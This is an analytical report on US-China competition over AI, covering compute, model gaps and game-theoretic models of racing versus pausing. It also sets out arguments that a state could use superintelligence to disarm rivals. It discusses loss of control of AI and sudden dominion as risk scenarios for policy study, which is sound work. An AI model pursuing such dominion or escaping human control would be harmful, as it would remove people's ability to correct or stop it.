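# Great-Power Rivalry and Cooperation on AI: Security, Environmental Strain and the Conditions for Joint Safety Work

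## Who is competing over AI, and for what

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. Both are great powers, meaning states able to shape the security of others worldwide. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the two far ahead of everyone else. Companies do most of the building, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States. In China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, they are a few giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Both governments regulate this work and buy its products, and the US government also restricts what Chinese companies may buy.

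A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, took about 10^25 operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 nearly seven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Export controls are laws that forbid or license the sale of goods to named countries or buyers, and here the goods are mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter greatly. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task,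 while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", in two words, for AI in general.

### What each side holds

Advanced AI needs chips, electricity, data and skilled people. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) calls these inputs together the AI stack and argues that no state other than the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of it. Even those two are some way from independence. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States is strong in designing chips (Nvidia's account for over 60% of the world's AI compute) and in owning them.

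Ownership of AI compute is lopsided by any measure, but the measures differ widely. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. By the end of that year, by Epoch's figures, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of all AI compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares only labs, and gives a ratio of sixteen to one between the compute of the top American labs and that of the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours applies the same ratio to the two countries as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the shares above. The sixteen-to-one ratio is the better guide to who can train the next frontier model, while five to one better reflects national capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute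 Forecast* puts China's share of world compute at about 11% now and assumes about 15% by 2031.

China's advantage is in electricity and raw materials. It generates about twice as much power as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry consumes almost two-thirds of that power, and that power yields little useful compute without the advanced chips and memory China lacks. China also refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, which electronics makers need.

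Talent is harder to assign to either side. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, 80,000 Hours reports, but many of them work in America. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. But Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports a Stanford finding that the flow of experts into the United States is slowing to a trickle. Researchers already there can stay while fewer arrive, and the drop in arrivals would take years to have a noticeable effect.

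Other states take part mostly as suppliers, hosts and customers. The European Union has ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the finest chips, and Mistral, a French model developer. Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch AI's capability index in May 2025, when the best American model scored near 147. The Gulf states provide money, energy and sites for data centres, and an institute in the United Arab Emirates released its own model, Falcon-40B, in 2023. Russia has no frontier model, but it has a large nuclear arsenal, so anything AI does to the safety of nuclear forces concerns it directly. Späth argues that all of these countries are in a different contest, in which they can get AI good enough for most strategic purposes without building a frontier model, but have to decide whom to depend on and on what terms.

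### How far apart the models are

The best American models lead the best Chinese ones by about four to nine months on most tests. Much of the variation in these estimates comes from differences in what the testers count.

In the most careful dated estimate for 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed, so this lag can stand in for the gap between the countries. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag grows to six months if the open model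 has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch says this may be an underestimate for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and closed labs do not always release their best work. Comparing open and closed models is also only a rough way to compare China and the United States, since Alibaba keeps some models closed and OpenAI has released an open one. Epoch's direct comparison of the two countries, which covers models up to December 2025, found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

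The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much private tests matter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the model about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks implied about two. On one set of mathematics contest problems, the model scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has not published, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI is part of a government competing over AI, but it committed to its list of tests in advance. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, similarly finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that testers who reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies may get degraded versions, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

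Claims that China has nearly caught up often rest on a small percentage gap. The Next Web (2026), summarising Stanford's index, put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3% in October. The 2.7% compares two ratings on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers: 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a ByteDance model. These ratings work like chess ratings and have no natural zero, so a percentage gap between them means very little. By the chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. That preference is some evidence about everyday use, but little evidence about the skills that worry defence ministries. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. A joint British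 and American test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), likewise found Kimi K3, the July model from China's Moonshot, significantly below the newest frontier systems.

China does far better on price. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max for $4.08, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. OpenAI's budget model was also cheap, at $4.35, but Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have all adopted Chinese models.

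The gap is perhaps surprisingly small given how little compute the Chinese labs have. One explanation is distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the American compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk concedes that there is little evidence for the second figure. If it is roughly right, the gap should widen when American labs guard their outputs better and chips get harder to rent. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported signs of this, with an estimated gap of up to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, another composite of benchmarks, the leading American model then scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47. However, the index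 had just changed its method, and a trade-press estimate is weaker evidence than Epoch's.

### What each government says it wants

The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, argued in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours that "every month counts" because America is only six to nine months ahead. Both parties share the aim of winning, which predates the plan. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces it through successive national security strategies and cites the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy, written under President Biden, which sought "decisive superiority on the battlefield".

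China's two main AI policy documents are "AI Plus", which concerns the spread of AI through the economy, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which concerns international rules. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan describes Chinese policymakers as racing for efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world, such as robots. They are also trying to make nearly the whole chip supply chain domestic. Some Chinese companies talk of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, but Chan does not see it as the main concern of the industry or the state. He attributes this partly to policy and partly to a shortage of compute and capital. Beijing might therefore put more emphasis on frontier AI if it had the chips.

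The Chinese programme is also partly military. According to He and Heeks, the People's Liberation Army has been moving toward what it calls "intelligentized warfare", even as Beijing condemns talk of a new cold war. In the 62 academic publications they review, critics of such talk argue that it exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms that want less regulation, and makes joint research harder. Some estimates of the gap come from people with a stake in its size, so estimates with a published method are preferable.

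Strictly speaking, a race is development in which each side gives up some safety for speed because it fears the other will reach the goal first. A plan with "race" in its title does not show that such a race is under way.

### The security dilemma

Even if both governments wanted only to be safe, they could still end up threatening each other. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. No world government protects either state, and neither can be sure what the other intends, so each has to plan around what the other could do.

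In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", Robert Jervis asked why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. He identified two conditions that make it worse. The first is that attacking is easier than defending, so states gain by striking first. The second is that offensive and defensive measures look alike, so a state cannot arm for protection without seeming to prepare an attack. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives four cases.

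| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Measures look alike** | Very intense dilemma; even contented states behave aggressively, and arms races are likely | Intense, but a state can often protect itself without endangering others |
| **Measures can be told apart** | Mild dilemma, though an aggressor may still strike later | Little or no dilemma; states can spend less on arms |

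AI is hard to place in this table, beginning with the question of likeness. A few applications are easy to classify, such as a drone's targeting module or software that reads hospital scans. General-purpose models are harder because their purpose depends on how they are used. Späth reports that the Pentagon's targeting system ran on Claude, a commercial chatbot, when it helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. ChinaTalk makes the same point about software: writing an attack program is ordinary coding aimed at someone else's systems. Counting data centres tells an inspector how much compute a state has but very little about what it is for, whereas counting missile silos gave some indication of what a state could do with them. AI therefore seems to belong mostly in the upper row, though perhaps not every system does.

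It is less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Software that analyses satellite images has helped Ukraine find Russian positions on Ukrainian territory, and similar data analysis helped the United States open an air campaign against Iran. A model that finds flaws in computer code can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Which side benefits more depends on how quickly people install the repairs and who had the model first. AI is used in so many weapons and tools that it may have no single balance between offence and defence. Some theorists, known as offensive realists, doubt that anyone can measure such a balance even for conventional arms.

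The theory also assumes that both states are mainly afraid. Historians do not usually describe the approach to war with Nazi Germany as a security dilemma, because Germany wanted conquest and reassurance would not have helped. Much of the American debate over China is about whether the rivalry is a security dilemma or China has aims that reassurance would not change. The two governments disagree about what export controls are for. Washington presents them as protection against Chinese cyber operations and military power, while Beijing calls them containment and vows to counter them.

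The rivalry raises three questions: whether it makes states less secure, whether it adds to the strain on energy, water and minerals, and under what conditions rival states can still work together on AI safety, as Washington and Beijing began to discuss at their 2026 summits.

No single kind of evidence settles either question. Formal models work out what follows from assumed payoffs, but cannot establish whether real governments have those payoffs. The assumed payoffs come from strategic arguments, which are only as good as those assumptions. Past arms races and treaties are real cases, but they involved different technology. Wargames and surveys record what people choose or say when little is at stake for them. The record since the chip controls began is short, and there is no world without the rivalry to compare it with. Measurements of power, water and mining are firmer, but attributing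 a share of the demand to the rivalry takes further argument. The diplomatic record contains what governments have promised each other, and technical studies can test whether one government could verify that another was keeping its promises.

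## What formal models of an AI race predict

A formal model of a race specifies what each side can choose and what each outcome is worth to it. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. In an equilibrium, two governments can each be making their best available move and still be heading for a disaster that neither wants.

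Much of the disagreement over AI is about which of two games the United States and China are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses, and races only if it expects the other to race. A promise to pause is nearly useless in a one-time prisoner's dilemma, because each government would race even if it were certain that the other would pause. In a trust dilemma, a credible promise can be enough to get both sides to pause.

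### More rivals, more enmity, more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

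A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, sets how widely the teams' capabilities vary. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

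The table gives the chance of disaster in a few cases, worked out from the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the danger because it is their only reason to overtake each other. Having more rivals raises it partly because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. With more teams, it is also more likely that one is close behind the leader.

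The winning team is more likely to cut corners on safety when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens much more often. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing one another's capabilities.

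There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner among many teams is rarely weak. The paper also acknowledges that secrecy hinders the trust rivals would need for any agreement to slow down.

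### Laggards and the side effects of safety research

In that model every team moves once, so no team can wait, learn and catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models a race over many periods. Two states advance by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period a state can wait or deploy the technology. A state at the middle level can choose between the most powerful version it can build and a weaker version it understands better. Choosing the more powerful version improves the state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. A state at the top level can deploy without risk. By assumption, both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

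One result is that a lagging state will deploy its inferior technology early, before it has learned to do so safely, if enmity is high and the technology has a decent chance of working. If it had caught up, it could have had the same performance at less risk and would have been more careful. Under these conditions, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is only moderate, or the state is so far behind that the gamble is not worthwhile, it waits, and the danger grows as it catches up.

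This makes the effect of American chip controls on safety ambiguous. They may push China so far behind that it stops trying to win, or they may leave it capable but frustrated, the kind of laggard that takes the largest risks. Chinese models that trail by four to nine months look more like the second case, though nobody has measured the quantities in the formal model for either country. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their result as advice to widen or narrow gaps. They would prefer that rivals reduce enmity, which never raises the risk in their model. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, explores a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries, on terms that both would keep without an enforcer.

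Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one simulation with fairly low enmity, both states avoid the riskiest version if its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20% per deployment. Below about 17%, both states use it at every stage. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall probability of disaster, because both states would start using a version they had been avoiding. Further cuts would bring the overall probability down again.

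Shared safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter rivals. They already deploy their riskiest systems, so making those systems safer is closer to a pure benefit. If the model is right about this, the objection that such research would encourage recklessness is weaker for the United States and China than for two states on better terms.

### When knowing the rival's progress helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, returned to the question of information and added luck. In the 2013 model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Here a lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on a number the authors call decisiveness, m:

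chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88% chance when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. The curse of knowledge, in which public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, arises only in highly decisive races with high enmity. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6. The result depends on decisiveness because openness has two opposite effects. Rivals who discover that they are close cut corners to win, while rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less hard. Luck weakens the temptation for close rivals in particular, because no sacrifice of safety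 makes either of them sure to win. Complete ignorance, including ignorance of one's own capability, is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

The paper illustrates this with Cold War races. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of mass-produced missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in a hurry, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. Sputnik is the opposite case, because a close rival's public demonstration made Washington speed up a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent. Both cases were chosen to fit the cells of the model, so they show what the mechanisms would look like but are weak evidence that they are common.

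Published estimates of the AI gap between the two countries make their relative positions partly public knowledge. Whether that openness helps depends on how decisive the race is, which cannot be determined from the estimates. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races tend to become more decisive as the route to success gets clearer, as happened with the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1942. If so, publishing the state of the race could be reassuring early on but harmful near the end.

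Two extensions of the race model matter for AI. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take more risk, because each state's precautions partly benefit its rival. If one state cares less about disasters than the other, the more careful state reduces its own precautions too when racing against it.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

These models deal with how much safety rivals give up, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they race at all. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence usually say that each state would have a reason to defect, and the paper sets out when that is true. It is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it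 safely.

Each of two states either races or pauses. Four variables decide which is better:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead. It is zero when the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states pay it, whoever caused it. It has no upper limit, whereas the 2013 model in effect fixed it at zero by treating a disaster as no worse than a hated rival's victory.
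- Technological uncertainty, σ, is meant to capture doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

The model assumes that a racing state that wins causes catastrophe with probability 0.15, and that a pausing state that wins never does. The 15% figure is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of very bad outcomes, but also note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%.

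The combinations of these variables fall into four "worlds".

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause without needing any assurance | C is high |
| **Trust** | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race | C is in a middle range and the states are close |
| **Preemption** | Both race | C is low, especially when the states are close |
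| **Subversion** | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner is well ahead and C is moderate |

The Trust world is a trust dilemma. The Preemption world includes the prisoner's dilemma and cases in which the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race regardless.

### A worked example

The following numbers illustrate how such a model works and are not a result from the paper. Two equal states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth W = 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. As in the paper, a racing winner causes catastrophe with probability 0.15. If only one state races, it wins with probability 0.9. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability 0.5.

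| This state | Its rival | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Races | Races | 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |
| Races | Pauses | 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) | 0.765 − 0.135C |
| Pauses | Races | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.15C | 0.1 − 0.135C |

When both states race, a racing project is certain to win, so each state faces the full 15% risk. When only one races, the risk is 0.9 × 0.15, or 13.5%, because the careful state has a 10% chance of winning.

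If a state expects its rival to pause, its payoff is 0.765 − 0.135C from racing and 0.5 from pausing. Racing is better when 0.135C is less than 0.265, or when C is below about 1.96. If the state expects its rival to race, its payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C from racing and 0.1 − 0.135C from pausing. Racing is then better when 0.015C is less than 0.325, or when C is below about 21.7.

When C is below 1.96, each state races whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would get 0.5 if both paused but gets only 0.425 − 0.15C when both race. When C is between 1.96 and 21.7, each state does best by matching its rival, which makes it a trust dilemma. Above 21.7, each state pauses whatever the other does.

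The trust range is wide because pausing alone barely reduces the risk of catastrophe. A state that stops while its rival continues cuts that risk only from 15% to 13.5%, while its chance of winning falls from 50% to 10%. It would accept that trade only if it feared catastrophe enormously. If both states stop, the risk falls to zero.

On this scale, C = 0 means a catastrophe is exactly as bad as losing to the rival. At C = 2, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is twice the drop from victory to defeat. A government that accepts the 15% figure is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks human extinction is worse than Chinese (or American) supremacy by more than this margin.

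States in the trust range may still not pause, because each needs enough confidence that its rival will pause too. Under the same payoffs, a state should pause only if it puts the chance of its rival pausing at 67% or more when C = 3, 38% or more when C = 5, and 14% or more when C = 10. A government that is more afraid of losing control of AI can therefore pause with less trust in its rival.

Restraint becomes easier when the prize for winning is smaller. At W = 0.5, a safe loss is worth 0.5 instead of nothing. The payoffs become 0.75 if both states pause, 0.6375 − 0.15C if both race, 0.815 − 0.135C for a lone racer and 0.4825 − 0.135C for a lone pauser. The prisoner's dilemma now ends when C reaches about 0.48, and both states pause unprompted when C is above about 10.3.

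The probability of catastrophe matters as much as its severity. If a racing winner causes catastrophe with probability 0.05 instead of 0.15, and W is again 1, the boundaries rise from 1.96 and 21.7 to about 7.9 and 75. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad a loss of control would be and still disagree about whether a pause makes sense, because one thinks catastrophe is three times as likely as the other does.

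### What changes when one state is ahead

The appendix to the paper by Roussel and colleagues gives the general formulas. With s for the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ for the boost that it gets from racing against a state that has paused, each state has two thresholds:

- It pauses in response to a pause if C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × R − 1. This is its cooperation threshold.
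- It pauses even against a racing rival if C is at least sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × R − 1. This is its unilateral threshold.

R is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It is one half when the states are equal and smaller when one's own state is the frontrunner, so a frontrunner can justify pausing at a lower C than a laggard can.

The worked example corresponds to a σ of about 0.068. In the paper's main case, σ is 0.1, a lone racer wins about 82% of the time instead of 90%, and the thresholds for equal states at W = 1 are about 1.6 and 8.9. The unilateral threshold is less than half its value in the example. It is very sensitive to how much a state gains by racing alone, which nobody knows. At σ = 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

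Roussel and colleagues take this to mean that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive. The mathematics supports a narrower reading, because somebody always wins in their model and σ only sets how much a lead affects who wins. Since σ is the inverse of decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, both papers find that rivals are more careful when a slight lead does not guarantee victory.

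The model's predictions change when one state has a lead. With a gap of Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. Both states then race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This middle range reproduces the frustrated laggard result from different assumptions. No value of C produces a trust dilemma, because the frontrunner no longer needs reassurance. An agreement across a large gap therefore mainly has to give the laggard a reason not to race, whereas near-equals each have to be convinced that the other will stop. Converting a gap of several months between American and Chinese models into a value of Δ would require knowledge of the whole race, including its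 end.

### How far the assumptions hold

The thresholds look precise, but they depend on simplifications, some of which make restraint look too easy and some too hard.

Each country is a single player in the model, although the companies that build its AI compete with one another. The 2013 model suggests a more dangerous race if every company counts as a team. A government can choose to pause only if it can make its companies pause. Roussel and colleagues add that a US president's party plays its own game over a four-year term, and might prefer a gain before the next election to a larger gain after it.

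The worked example also assumes that both states have the same C and know it. If one government's C is instead 1 and the other's is 10, the first races whatever its rival does. The second would pause if its rival did, but its C is far below the 21.7 needed to pause while the other races, so it races too. One unworried government is therefore enough to cause a race between two otherwise equal states. If neither knows how worried the other is, each also has to guess whether the other will pause.

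In the model, the race ends when one side builds powerful AI. If powerful AI instead arrives gradually, or the loser can build its own version within months, the value of winning (W) falls and restraint gets easier. But a loser that keeps building can also cause a catastrophe, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this weakens both sides' reasons to be careful.

The models assume that safety work only slows development, and without that slowdown the dilemma disappears. If racing alone gave no advantage in the worked example, a lone racer would get 0.425 − 0.075C, which is always less than the 0.5 it would get by pausing. Some safety work probably has benefits that make up for the delay, since an army has little use for a system that ignores orders. Long tests and halted training runs more plausibly only cause delay. The models may therefore fit a moratorium better than they fit everyday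 safety engineering.

When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins superintelligence safely, and each has an even chance of being the winner. In a real moratorium, neither would win while it lasted. If each government valued the moratorium at 0.7, the prisoner's dilemma in the worked example would end when C reached about 0.5. If each valued it at 0.3, perhaps because it expected to win the race, the dilemma would last until C reached about 3.4.

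Finally, the game in the model is played only once, while real governments deal with each other for decades. When a game is repeated, the threat of later retaliation can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if each side can tell when the other has cheated.

### If only relative power counts

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in a short passage of *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a long paper about the economy. They describe the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a rivalry coefficient greater than zero. Aligning AI with human intentions slows the growth of capability, so a country that slows down for safety falls behind. In equilibrium, both countries reduce safety to the lowest workable level.

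The conclusion follows because the formula for a country's security leaves out catastrophe, so nothing in it favors slowing down. Even without rivalry (ψ = 0), a country with this formula would cut safety to the minimum, because it values capability and gives safety no value. The formula alone produces a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1. At lower values, two equal countries that both race end up with more "security" than two that both hold back. The dilemma then appears only if the danger is counted separately, as Catalini and colleagues do when they compare the outcome with the safety level that would be best for the world.

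They leave catastrophe out of the calculation because, they argue, governments give more weight to an immediate danger, such as defeat by a rival, than to a prospective one, such as a loss of control. This claim about how leaders think may well be right. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it is equivalent to leaders acting as if C were small, and that model also predicts a race when C is small. The two papers differ much more on what governments fear than on what follows from those fears.

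The models are most useful for identifying the beliefs that would make restraint rational. A government has reason to pause if it thinks that losing control of AI would be considerably worse than losing the race, that racing makes loss of control fairly likely, that it could survive coming second, and that its rival thinks much the same. The claim that self-interest always forces states to race is false as a matter of logic.

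The model does not establish whether leaders in Washington or Beijing hold these beliefs. Roussel and colleagues infer that the perceived C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Those are signs of concern, but the model depends on how much worse than defeat a government thinks a catastrophe would be. A leader can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still consider falling behind the more immediate danger.

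## The strategic arguments for and against seeking dominance

Formal models of a race represent the winner's prize as a number, but strategists have to say what the prize would be. They describe digital dominion, in which one power can coerce others because it controls AI systems, chips, computing services or data they depend on. This could happen suddenly, if one state built superintelligence first and used it to disarm its rivals, or gradually, as other states came to rely on one power's technology until they could no longer refuse its demands without serious harm.

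### Sudden dominion and slow dominion

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the argument that a lead in AI could suddenly give one state dominion over the others. Once AI systems take over the research that improves AI, the speed of progress depends on how good those systems are, so the leader keeps pulling further ahead and even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The leader then uses its AI to develop drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that cripple a rival's ability to retaliate. Eventually it can neutralise any opponent with little harm to itself, and it shuts down every other AI programme by threat or by force. The argument assumes that the state can control its own AI.

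*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck a rival's critical infrastructure without warning, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Under a "strategic monopoly", the rival would lose that ability too.

A strategic monopoly depends on several conditions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that military capability would have to increase suddenly and by enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. During a gradual increase, other states could build their own systems or interfere with the leader's. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also report the objections that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it has any effect, and that spies may pass it to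 a rival first.

A state can also gain dominance slowly, without a breakthrough. The legal scholar Anu Bradford writes of "digital empires", whose technology and rules reach well beyond their own borders. Späth says nearly every state lives in "managed dependency", meaning that it can choose whom it relies on but cannot stop relying on others. He considers talent the hardest input to replace, because by some estimates fewer than 1,000 people in the world can build and advance frontier models.

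A power that controls chips, cloud services or models can withhold them, raise their price or attach conditions to their use. For instance, it could cut off a country's cloud services during a trade dispute. Such measures could do serious economic damage, but they could not disarm a nuclear state.

Slow dominion also has limits. Even the United States and China depend on foreign suppliers, so a state that exploits others' dependence risks retaliation. Späth finds that states keep some bargaining power where there are several suppliers, as there are for compute, and have almost none where there is only one. The most important limit is probably open-weight models. A government that has downloaded one can keep using it after it falls out with the supplier, as long as it has chips to run it on. But Späth warns that open models may not always catch up with closed ones as quickly as they have so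 far. If American labs found a way to prevent distillation, states relying on open models would be left with models that lag further behind.

Slow dominion is already partly visible in market shares and supply chains, while sudden dominion is a forecast. The case for an all-out race depends mostly on sudden dominion, since a country can sell chips and cloud services to half the world without being first to superintelligence.

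### The case for getting there first

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reported that this was the top of its 32 recommendations, and that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commission considered the United States and China "neck and neck" in critical technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

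Others had already made the argument in more detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did so in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

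Advocates of racing to build superintelligence argue first that coming second is dangerous. If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, a state without it would depend for its survival on the goodwill of a state that has it. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. American restraint would not remove that danger unless China also held back, and advocates of racing doubt that it would.

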